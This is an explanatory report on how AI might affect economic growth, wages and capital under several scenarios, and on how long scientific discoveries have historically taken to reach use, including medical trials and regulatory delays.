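The most doubtful number in the extreme scenario may be the capital stock. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI means extra capital worth about two years of American GDP. Firms would have to build this in less than four years, which would take more than half of GDP a year on top of normal investment. Some of the money could come from abroad, but the amount of construction would still be extraordinary.

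Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. They admit that ordinary saving wouldn't supply that much capital in five years, but argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two.

The assumed supply of capital largely determines whether workers gain. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in earnings, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower. With unlimited capital at the usual return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher. In the substantial scenario, the effect on the average wage ranges from −1.6 to +5.6 percent. Scarce capital hurts workers because AI takes over their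 tasks while the equipment that would make them more productive elsewhere becomes expensive.

Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs also depends on how quickly their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, their pay would be 42 percent lower but their unemployment rate would be only 2.6 percent. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI and their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent.

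### What the scenarios leave out

The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also omits most of the ways better research could speed up automation, and AI has a small effect on innovation in all three scenarios. Including either rapid progress in robotics or the missing effects of research would probably raise the model's growth estimates.

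Other omissions make the effects on workers look too mild. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but people who change occupation often take a large pay cut. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, government policy, and the further job losses that can follow when unemployed people spend less.

Acemoglu, Autor and other outside economists commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language version, reports several unresolved objections. Some reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

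The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so today's small effects on productivity and employment fit all of them. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply a GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is useful as a measure of public expectations, but most people have little basis for judging how quickly firms will adopt AI, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it.

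### Why Daron Acemoglu's estimate is so low

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Over ten years this comes to about 0.7 percent, the same TFP gain that the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

He multiplied shares by gains in essentially the same way. His result is low because he judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were of little value, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate.

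Acemoglu's estimate is a useful warning that a technology can affect many tasks and still add little to growth if firms use it on few of them and save little each time. It is much weaker as a forecast for the 2030s because its inputs describe earlier AI systems, and AI agents can now complete whole projects that the systems of 2024 could only help with. The method also assumes that the affected tasks stay the same for ten years.

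### If machines could do everything

The weak-link ceiling disappears if machines can do every task, physical ones included. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this case. The simplest is

Y = A × K + B × L

K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are the amounts that a unit of each produces. Machines and people are now perfect substitutes, so output can grow through more machines alone. Those machines can build more machines, and a shortage of workers doesn't slow them down.

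Suppose each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, society invests 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year, without any new inventions. If inventors also keep improving the machines, each dollar of machines produces more and growth accelerates. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, stresses in a technical note that the size of such a takeoff depends on investment, depreciation and whether land, energy or materials run short.

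Automation could raise growth substantially even if the supply of land is limited. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources receive 5 percent of income, and capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent as machines replace people. The long-run growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, economic growth rises from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year. The formula assumes that other inputs can partly replace natural resources, and if some resource were irreplaceable, growth would eventually stop.

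Labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly all these models, but wages could still rise. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds. Wages could also fall, for instance if robots became so productive that firms bought them instead of equipment for human workers.

These results come from models of full automation, which includes physical as well as cognitive work. An AI system that can design a factory but can't pour its concrete still leaves physical tasks that limit growth, so it would be a mistake to cite these growth rates as forecasts for better chatbots and software agents.

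### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) how fast the American economy would grow. Each person gave an overall forecast and another that assumed rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

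Median forecasts of annual GDP growth (Karger and colleagues):

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. Their median growth forecast for the late 2040s assuming rapid progress is only one percentage point above their overall forecast. People who expected growth near its historical rate gave reasons including slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure.

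The forecasts for the late 2020s are five-year averages, while the headline rates in Korinek's scenarios are for the last year only, so the two differ less than they seem to. Over the same five years, annual growth averages about 2.3 percent in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 7.6 percent in the extreme one. Forecasters who assume rapid progress therefore expect something close to the substantial scenario by 2030.

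The respondents' forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to reconcile with the task model. The survey described machines that can do most work as cheaply and reliably as people, and twenty years is a long time for firms not to adopt them. Growth may surge in the 2030s and slow by 2045, which the survey would have missed because it asked about only two periods. Many respondents may also have started from past growth rates and adjusted them too little. They disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive.

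The researchers invited thousands of people, but the sample included only 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent a year, and some AI experts expected more than 10 percent.

### How the scenarios compare with industrialisation

A rich country today already grows faster than Britain did while it industrialised. For a fair comparison, the table uses the scenarios' GDP growth minus labour force growth. It shows how long it would take to repeat Britain's gain of 1780 to 1900 at each final growth rate.

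| Economy | Yearly growth of output per worker | Years to repeat Britain's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1900 | 0.9% | 120 |
| United States without AI | 1.7% | 61 |
| Modest scenario | 2.1% | 49 |
| Substantial scenario | 5.1% | 20 |
| Extreme scenario | 15.1% | 7 |

In the final year of the modest scenario, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, about as much as Crafts estimates steam added at its peak, between 1850 and 1870. Steam kept that up for two decades, but the scenario covers less than four years. In the substantial scenario, AI adds 3.4 points, far more than steam ever did. In the extreme scenario, American GDP grows by 40 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, whereas British output per worker took sixty years to grow by 46 percent.

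It is less clear that such growth could last as long as industrialisation did. If cognitive automation can multiply output by at most 2.6 with the same workers and capital, and TFP keeps growing at the extreme scenario's final rate, the remaining gain would run out in about thirteen more years. After that, growth would have to come from robots, new inventions or more investment. Industrialisation continued for more than a century because engineers and inventors kept finding new kinds of work for machines to do.

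### Would human labour stay scarce?

Korinek thinks AI could reverse one of industrialisation's main effects on workers. In farming societies, land was the scarce input. Industrial economies could keep building machines but couldn't produce workers in the same way, so labour became the scarce input. As capital per worker grew, wages rose with output in the long run. If firms can add AI workers by buying more computing power, labour is no longer scarce in the same sense.

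David Autor's research gives a reason to doubt that this will happen soon. New technology has repeatedly created new kinds of work, such as web development and data science. Autor and Thompson also argue that automation can raise pay in an occupation if machines take over its simpler tasks, but that pay falls if they take over the expert ones. Autor therefore doesn't rule out Korinek's outcome.

Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have protected workers so far, but point out that people have a finite set of abilities. Once machines have all of them, they can do the new tasks too. The argument is sound, but it applies only when machines can match people at everything, including physical work, and do it more cheaply. Even then, people might want human carers, athletes and priests. Before that point, automation can make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as it does with electricians'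 work in the extreme scenario.

The creation of new tasks was already slowing before language models appeared. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but replaced only about half of the tasks lost to automation between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario assumes this ratio stays at one half, and the extreme scenario assumes it falls to zero.

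## How long have discoveries taken to be put to use?

Economic growth could speed up without discoveries reaching users any sooner. To judge whether AI will shorten the lag between discovery and use, we need to know how long it has been until now. Published averages range from about three years to nearly fifty, mostly because researchers measure the lag to different endpoints. Another scientist may cite a paper within a few years, but a whole industry may take decades to become more productive because of it.

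### The 1966 estimate

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which the US Congress set up in 1964, concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that the lag between discovery and commercial application had shortened. Its evidence came mainly from Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950.

Lynn divided the lag into two stages. The first, incubation, runs from the basic discovery and the proof that it is technically feasible until commercial development begins. The second, commercial development, starts when someone sees the commercial potential and commits money to development, and ends when the product or process is introduced.

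Average years from discovery to commercial introduction (Lynn):

| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, and 21 of those came from shorter incubation, the stage when people knew that something could work but nobody was turning it into a product. A tool that only sped up commercial development could have removed at most 7 of the original 37 years.

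Edwin Mansfield studied 12 other innovations in four industries and also tracked their spread among firms. They took an average of about 14 years to go from invention to innovation, then another 1 to 15 years to be adopted by half the firms in an industry. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for later innovations to spread faster. The commission warned that a small number of case studies could not be conclusive, but still thought the evidence pointed to faster development.

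### Lists of famous inventions

Klein disagreed in *From Invention to Commercialization*. He was a licensing director at the chemical company Monsanto and was arguing for long patent protection, so he had a reason to find long lags. He took most of his cases from histories compiled by the economist John Jewkes and two colleagues. One list shows the time from invention to commercial success for 20 major chemical products. Silicones took 39 years, penicillin 16, nylon 11 and the insecticide DDT only 3.

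The 20 products took an average of 10 years and a median of 8. Klein repeated another writer's statement that fewer than half took less than ten years, but in his own table 11 of the 20 did.

In a separate list of nine innovations from the research institute Battelle, the average time from first conception to first realisation was 18 years. The heart pacemaker took 32 years. Some doctors opposed it, the Second World War diverted medical resources, and the electronics and materials it needed did not yet exist. The video recorder needed only existing technology and took six years.

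Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the typical lag from invention to innovation was 15 to 40 years. Lists like these show how much lags vary, but their averages depend heavily on which inventions the compiler considers important, and they leave out discoveries that nobody ever used.

### From academic science to productivity

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, used statistics instead of case histories. He measured accumulated academic science and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. For example, if chemists published unusually many papers in the 1940s, and productivity in industries that depend on chemistry grew unusually fast in the 1960s but not in the 1950s, a lag of about 20 years would fit the data best.

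Adams found a lag of roughly 20 years between the appearance of academic research and its effect on productivity in the industries that used it. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, which includes fields such as engineering, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries. For example, physics research might improve electronics, which might then improve machine tools.

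With lags this long, the value of basic research is sensitive to interest rates. A benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth $55 today at an interest rate of 3 percent but only $31 at 6 percent. If the benefit arrives in five years, the same rise in rates reduces its value only from $86 to $75. Adams therefore expected basic research to shrink relative to development when real interest rates rise.

Such estimates are imprecise. Scientific publications and productivity both tend to grow over time, so it is hard to tell a lag of 15 years from one of 25.

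Adams's later paper with Clemmons and Stephan, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), seems to contradict the 20-year figure. It measured how long after publication a scientific paper was cited in another paper. The most common lag averaged three years, both between universities and between firms and universities. Between firms it was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same firms.

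Both results can be right because they measure different things. A company's chemists might cite a university paper three years after it was published and develop a material from it by year 12. Most of the industry's factories might be using the material by year 20. The most common lag is also usually shorter than the average. If ten papers cite a discovery after 3, 3, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 21 years, the most common lag is 3 years but the average is 10.

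Most research therefore seems to become known quickly, and much of the delay comes later. But some technically useful work goes unnoticed for a long time. Researchers use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that almost nobody cites for years and that then attract a lot of attention. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 of them in physics. Patents cited 16 percent of these papers, compared with about 4 percent of papers in general, and the first patent citation came an average of 13.7 years after publication.

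### What patents can show

Patents allow much larger samples. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed the citations connecting 4.8 million American patents with 32 million papers. A paper cited directly by a patent is at distance one, and a paper cited by that paper is at distance two. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 percent led to a later patent, typically at a distance of two to four. Science therefore usually reaches inventors through other research, and each step takes time.

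The lag looks much shorter when measured to the first patent that cites a paper directly. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* reports an average of 4.7 years for medical papers published between 1990 and 2019. But that average covers only the papers that patents had cited, about 2 percent of the 43 million.

Other studies start with patents and measure the age of the papers they cite. The average age was 10.5 years in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), on how people interact with computers, and 8.8 years in *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These figures are higher partly because they include later citations of old papers, not only the first citation of each paper. None of these studies shows when anyone used the invention, because a company can hold a patent for years without making anything.

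### Farm research

Some of the best evidence on the whole path from research to productivity comes from farming. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) summarises a study that compared farm productivity in 48 American states between 1949 and 2002 with public spending on farm research since 1890. The effect on productivity peaked 24 years after the spending and had mostly faded after 35, though some of it lasted for 50.

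Economists who study industrial research, by contrast, usually assume that research has its full effect immediately and then loses about 15 percent of it each year, so less than half remains after five years. Alston and colleagues call this implausible because it leaves no time to do the research, develop a product or persuade anyone to use it. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) extends the criticism with evidence from other industries.

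The 24-year peak is less certain than the general finding that lags are long. When the economists used a different form of equation, the peak moved to year 13, but the equation fitted the data less well.

Hybrid corn spread slowly across the United States because breeders had to adapt the seed to each region's soil and climate. In 1918 Donald Jones, at a research station in Connecticut, suggested a practical way of crossing inbred lines to produce more vigorous plants. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 10 percent of their corn land in 1936 and on 90 percent four years later, but hybrids did not cover 80 percent of the country's corn land until 1950, 32 years after Jones's suggestion.

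Genetically engineered corn took 13 years to reach 80 percent adoption, compared with 19 for hybrid corn. But researchers had first spent 10 to 20 years developing the technology, and regulatory approval may have added another 5 to 10. The total time, including development and approval, was probably about the same for both kinds of corn.

Research can also stay useful for decades. Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its family tree, and nearly a quarter of them date from before 1920.

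### From one country to another

The longest averages come from studies of how technologies spread around the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The average includes poor countries that adopted very late, so it is not comparable with Lynn's 14 years to a first commercial product.

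Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from how the use of each technology grew. In their model, growth is fastest soon after a technology arrives and then slows, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably adopted the technology recently. An earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average adoption lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so lags of ten years and of eighty were both within the normal range. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18 percent.

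Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average adoption lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Even after adopting the technologies, developing countries used them only about half as intensively as rich ones.

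### Where the 17 years in medicine come from

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant) traces that number to three works that measured different things.

| Work | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000), various treatments | Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
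| Grant and colleagues (2003), care of newborn babies | Earliest of four generations of papers | Most recent generation | 13 to 21 |
| Wratschko (2009), drugs | Discovery of the drug | Sale of the drug | 10 to 17 |

Balas and Boren got their figure of 17 years by adding together averages from separate studies of separate stages, without following any treatment for that long. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years. In the study of newborn care, three of the five advances took exactly 17 years, but the period measured ended with a research paper. For drugs, 17 years was the upper limit.

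Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on medical lags and found few they could compare. Some measured the lag from ethical approval, others from publication or the start of clinical trials. Only one measured it through to use in practice. Many stopped at publication or an official guideline, but doctors may adopt a treatment long before or after a guideline recommends it. For 25 years, doctors gave the drug lidocaine to prevent complications of heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked.

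Individual cases also vary widely around these averages. In one study of highly cited research on treatments, the median time from a treatment's first description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half took between 14 and 44 years. An average of 17 years is therefore compatible with much faster cases, such as the COVID-19 vaccines.

Morris and colleagues suggest that estimates may cluster around 17 years because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture longer lags. The exact figure matters when governments decide whether research is worth funding. For British research on heart disease, the annual return from health benefits was 13 percent assuming a 10-year lag, 9 percent assuming 17 years and 6 percent assuming 25 years. Some of the delay is useful because it gives researchers time to find out whether a treatment is safe and works.

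### Have lags really been shrinking?

Lynn's average lags fell from 37 years to 14, and those of Fink and colleagues from 50 to 15, which suggests that lags have been shrinking for a century. But the samples leave out the recent discoveries that will take longest to apply, because they have not been put to use yet, a problem statisticians call truncation.

Suppose scientists make ten discoveries in each of 1900, 1920 and 1940. Of each ten, five take 10 years to reach use and five take 40. In 1965 a historian lists every discovery that is in use.

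| Year of discovery | In use by 1965 | Average lag of those in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10 of 10 | 25 years |
| 1920 | 10 of 10 | 25 years |
| 1940 | 5 of 10 | 10 years |

The lag seems to have fallen from 25 years to 10 only because the list leaves out five discoveries from 1940 that will not reach use until 1980. The historian could avoid this mistake by measuring the share of all discoveries that reached use within ten years, which is half in every case.

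Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can also measure how long discoveries take to be applied. It keeps discoveries that nobody has applied in the sample and counts them as "not yet applied". *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) used it to study papers on making AI safe and fair. These papers took more than eight years on average to reach patents, but far less time to reach public code repositories.

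When data stop at a fixed date, lags can appear to shrink sharply because recent patents have had less time to be cited. In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), the average time before later patents cited an AI patent was 13.7 years for patents from the 1990s, 9.8 years for the 2000s and 4.3 years for the 2010s. The data end in 2019, so a patent from 2015 could not have a lag of more than four years. The study attributes the low figure for the 2010s to this cutoff.

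Klein's 20 chemical products even show opposite trends depending on how one sorts them.

Average years from invention to commercial success (calculated from Klein's list):

| Sorted by | Earliest 8 products | Latest 12 products |
|---|---|---|
| Year of invention | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Year of commercial success | 8.0 | 11.5 |

Sorting innovations by date of invention makes the lag seem to shrink, because late inventions with long lags are missing from the list. Sorting by date of commercial success makes it seem to grow, because the earliest invention on the list dates from 1902, so a product that succeeded in 1913 could not have taken 39 years. Klein sorted by commercial success when he argued that lags were not shrinking. The last three innovations on the Battelle list to reach use took 19 years on average, but the three that began last took about 10.

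Lynn's figures avoid the simplest form of truncation because he can't have sorted the cases by date of discovery. Commercial development of all his innovations had begun by 1950, so any discovery made after 1945 would have had an incubation of five years at most, but the average in his last group was nine years.

His sample is also small. It has 20 innovations across three periods, or about seven in each, so a single case like silicones could raise a period's average by several years. Incubation also varied by type of innovation, averaging 13 years for consumer products and 28 for industrial ones, and 12 years for federally funded projects and 24 for private ones. If the post-war group contained more consumer products or federally funded projects, its average would have been lower even if incubation had not shortened for any type.

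An expansion of research can have the same effect. If scientists in the example suddenly doubled their steady rate of discovery, the extra discoveries that were quick to apply would reach the market first. The average lag of newly launched products would fall from 25 years to 20 and stay there until the slower discoveries reached the market too.

### What survives the correction

The strongest evidence that lags have shortened comes from the spread of technologies between countries. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived faster throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before digital technology. Inventions from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries have had plenty of time to show long lags, so truncation is unlikely to explain the whole trend. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that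 countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The 15-year figure for technologies from after 2000 is much less reliable, because none of them has existed long enough to have a lag of 40 years.

Within a single country, the evidence for faster spread is weaker. Grubler collected two overlapping samples of American technologies and social changes, and measured how long each took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent. The average was 41 years in one sample and 57.5 in the other, though cars replaced horses in only 12. The average pace of change rose over time, but Grubler cautions that the samples include more cases from recent periods. Society may also change faster because more technologies are spreading at once, even if none spreads faster than before.

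There is no clear trend in the time between research and invention. The average age of the papers cited in brain-computer interface patents rose and fell between 6.5 and 10.3 years. In human-computer interaction, the age of the newest paper that a patent cited rose from less than 5 years in 1989 to about 10 in 2011. That increase may be partly an illusion, because the field's main conferences were still new in 1989 and had few old papers to cite.

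After 1990, the time before a sleeping beauty in medicine was first cited by a patent fell by about 7 percent a year. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) links this to growth in the number of patents and in how often they cite science. When more patents cite more papers, the first citation tends to come sooner, even if nobody is putting research to use any faster.

Truncation will also distort early evidence about AI. Suppose AI helped find two similar materials in 2022, one that takes four years to reach factories and one that takes 15. A list of materials in use in 2026 would include only the first. Any list of AI-assisted discoveries already in use will therefore show short lags, whether or not AI has made application faster. A fair test would compare the share of AI-assisted discoveries in use after five years with the share for similar discoveries made without AI, counting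 unused discoveries in both groups.

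## What would shorten the gap between discovery and application?

Faster reasoning shortens only the time spent reasoning between discovery and application. Before a discovery is useful outside the laboratory, somebody has to notice that it could be useful, design a product, test it, get permission to sell it, build the capacity to make it and find the first users. All six stages involve both thinking and waiting, whether for cells to grow, patients to enrol, committees to meet or factories to be built.

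### Thinking time and waiting time

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the time behind a typical discovery is thinking and how much is waiting, so the table uses made-up figures for a hypothetical product that takes 12 years, with 4 years of thinking and 8 of waiting.

| Stage | Years of thinking | Years of waiting | What could cut the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a use | 1.5 | 0.5 | search across fields |
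| Design | 1.5 | 0.5 | simulation, better choice of experiments, automated laboratories |
| Testing | 0.5 | 4.5 | earlier measures of success, overlapping trials |
| Approval | 0.25 | 0.75 | reviewing data as they arrive |
| Building capacity | 0.25 | 1.25 | building before approval |
| First use | 0 | 0.5 | agreeing on payment in advance |
| Total | 4 | 8 | |

If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the 4 years it takes would shrink to 0.4 and the product would take 8.4 years. Even instant thinking would leave 8 years of waiting. Halving the waits would also bring the total to 8 years, without any faster thinking. Halving the waits and making the thinking ten times faster would bring it to 4.4 years.

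The rate of progress in a field can rise by more than this. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the task model of the economy to research, where weak links again limit the gain from AI. In his model, if a laboratory spends 20 percent of its budget on machines of all kinds and they become 10 percent more productive, progress speeds up by about 2 percent. If machines do half the tasks at almost no cost, the laboratory can spend the savings on the other half, for example by running more experiments at the same time. It then makes more discoveries per year, although a five-year experiment still takes five years.

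### Finding a use and designing a product

Noticing that a finding is useful is mostly thinking, and AI has an advantage here. Each scientist knows a shrinking share of what humanity knows, so Jones expects AI to be good at combining knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered.

Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that uses part of the immune system of bacteria. He writes that biologists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. The example is weaker than it looks, because in the 1980s biologists had found only some odd repeated sequences of DNA. They first showed by experiment that these belonged to an immune system in 2007, and the editing method followed five years later. A better reader of the literature might have suggested the right experiments sooner, but somebody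 would still have had to do them.

Design alternates between thinking and experiments. Suppose a team needs five rounds of tests on cells. Each round takes one week for the cells to grow and three weeks to book equipment, prepare samples and analyse results, for a total of 20 weeks. An automated laboratory that cuts the three weeks to half a week reduces the total to 7.5 weeks. If AI also chooses the experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the total falls to 4.5 weeks. Growing the cells takes three of those weeks, and only a simulation good enough to replace some of the rounds could reduce that.

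ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, is paying for work of this kind. According to MyChesCo's *ARPA-H Launches AI Research Program for Chronic Diseases*, the agency wants AI systems that can identify what is missing from models of a disease and recommend experiments to fill the gap. It also plans a network of laboratories that can reproduce one another's results.

### Why testing takes so long

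Most of the evidence on individual stages comes from medicine, where regulators require companies to follow set steps. New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for the right dose and signs of benefit, and Phase III tests in a large group whether the drug works.

ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites an average of 95 months for the clinical phase of drug development and 31 months for the work before it. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, finds a median of about 8 years from the start of Phase I to approval. The trade association BIO puts the average at 10.5 years. The IQVIA and BIO figures come from different samples, and a few very slow drugs can raise an average well above the median.

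Biology accounts for some of this time. According to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from a society of regulatory specialists, heart drug trials last longer than psychiatric trials. Heart trials need many patients and long follow-up, while a questionnaire can soon show whether a psychiatric patient's symptoms have improved. Other delays have more to do with organisation. ITIF (2024), a technology think tank, lists slower enrolment and more "white space", the idle time between phases.

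Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics partly support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points needs about a quarter as many patients as one that lowers it by 5, and a smaller trial is quicker to fill. But if doctors need to know whether patients are alive after five years, they have to wait five years however well the drug works.

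A surrogate measure can avoid that wait. It is an early sign, such as bone density, that predicts an outcome people care about, such as fractures. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a measure for osteoporosis trials. Teslo says the science was good enough and attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, little money for work that would benefit everyone, and a slow, unclear approval process. AI could analyse the combined data quickly, but only after the companies agreed to share them.

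Surrogate measures can also mislead, and a bad one can speed the adoption of a drug that harms people. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The suppression seemed a good sign, but a trial found that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die.

### Permission and capacity

Regulators spend less time on drugs than the total delay suggests. Before a first trial in people, an American company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the application takes effect after 30 days. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes much longer waits before and after those 30 days. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting and its application, though companies use part of this time for necessary tests. Ethics reviews and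 contract negotiations can then add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of the final trial plan. HHS wants to win early trials back from Australia and China, so it has a reason to stress the contrast.

Drug companies cause some of the delay. Some submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability, when the FDA needs only enough to cover the planned trial. According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data that a first trial requires. That saving would be worthwhile, but small compared with the eight or more years that usually follow.

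The FDA's final review is also short. Its goals are 6 months for priority drugs and 10 months for others, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. An instant decision would therefore remove less than a tenth of the 10.5 years that BIO reports.

The United States is now trying to cut the waits between steps in drug development. In April 2026 HHS announced that two trials would send results to the FDA as they came in. In September the FDA launched a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions to speed up first tests in people (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency's acting head has since spoken of significant interest (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*). Draft guidance clarifies when a company may rely on one good trial plus supporting evidence, according to the law firm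 Ropes & Gray (2026). HHS is also considering ending separate trial phases altogether, which would be the largest change (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*). All of these efforts are too recent to have shortened the path of any approved drug.

Even an approved treatment needs people or factories to supply it. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, report that a shortage of trained therapists held up cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, until somebody paid to train more. But adoption can also be quick. England decided in 2008 to screen for dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen, and the programme soon covered 300,000 people a year.

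### A shorter path or more successes?

AI could improve medicine a great deal without getting any drug approved faster. Teslo argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from how long its trials take, and criticises Amodei for suggesting in an interview that better drug design would cut trials to about a year. According to BIO, a drug entering Phase I has a 7.9 percent chance of approval. If AI doubled that chance, 100 candidates would yield about 16 approved drugs instead of 8, but each would still take 10.5 years on average.

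Osteoporosis is Teslo's best evidence that good predictions do not necessarily make trials short or cheap. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 84 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

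Patients may still get a first treatment sooner when more candidates succeed. Suppose a company tests one drug at a time, and a failure takes 4 years and a success takes 10. With a 10 percent chance of success, it can expect nine failures before the first success, so the average wait is 46 years. With a 20 percent chance, it can expect four failures and a wait of 26 years. The successful drug takes 10 years in both cases, but fewer drugs fail before it. Companies test drugs side by side, so real waits are much shorter, but a higher success rate shortens them for the same reason.

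### How the COVID-19 vaccines were so fast

The best-known case of a shorter path began on 11 January 2020, when a Chinese team published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. In June 2020, when nobody knew whether any vaccine would work, Hanney and colleagues asked how the 17-year gap between medical research and its application could be cut to 17 months. Two of them had helped trace the 17-year figure.

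They used a matrix, a chart with four groups of parallel tracks: discovery research, research in people, public policy and clinical practice. Each track has its own timeline, and work on one can begin before work on another has finished. They had already identified four ways to save time, all of which vaccine developers were using: spending more, working in parallel, taking risks and improving procedures.

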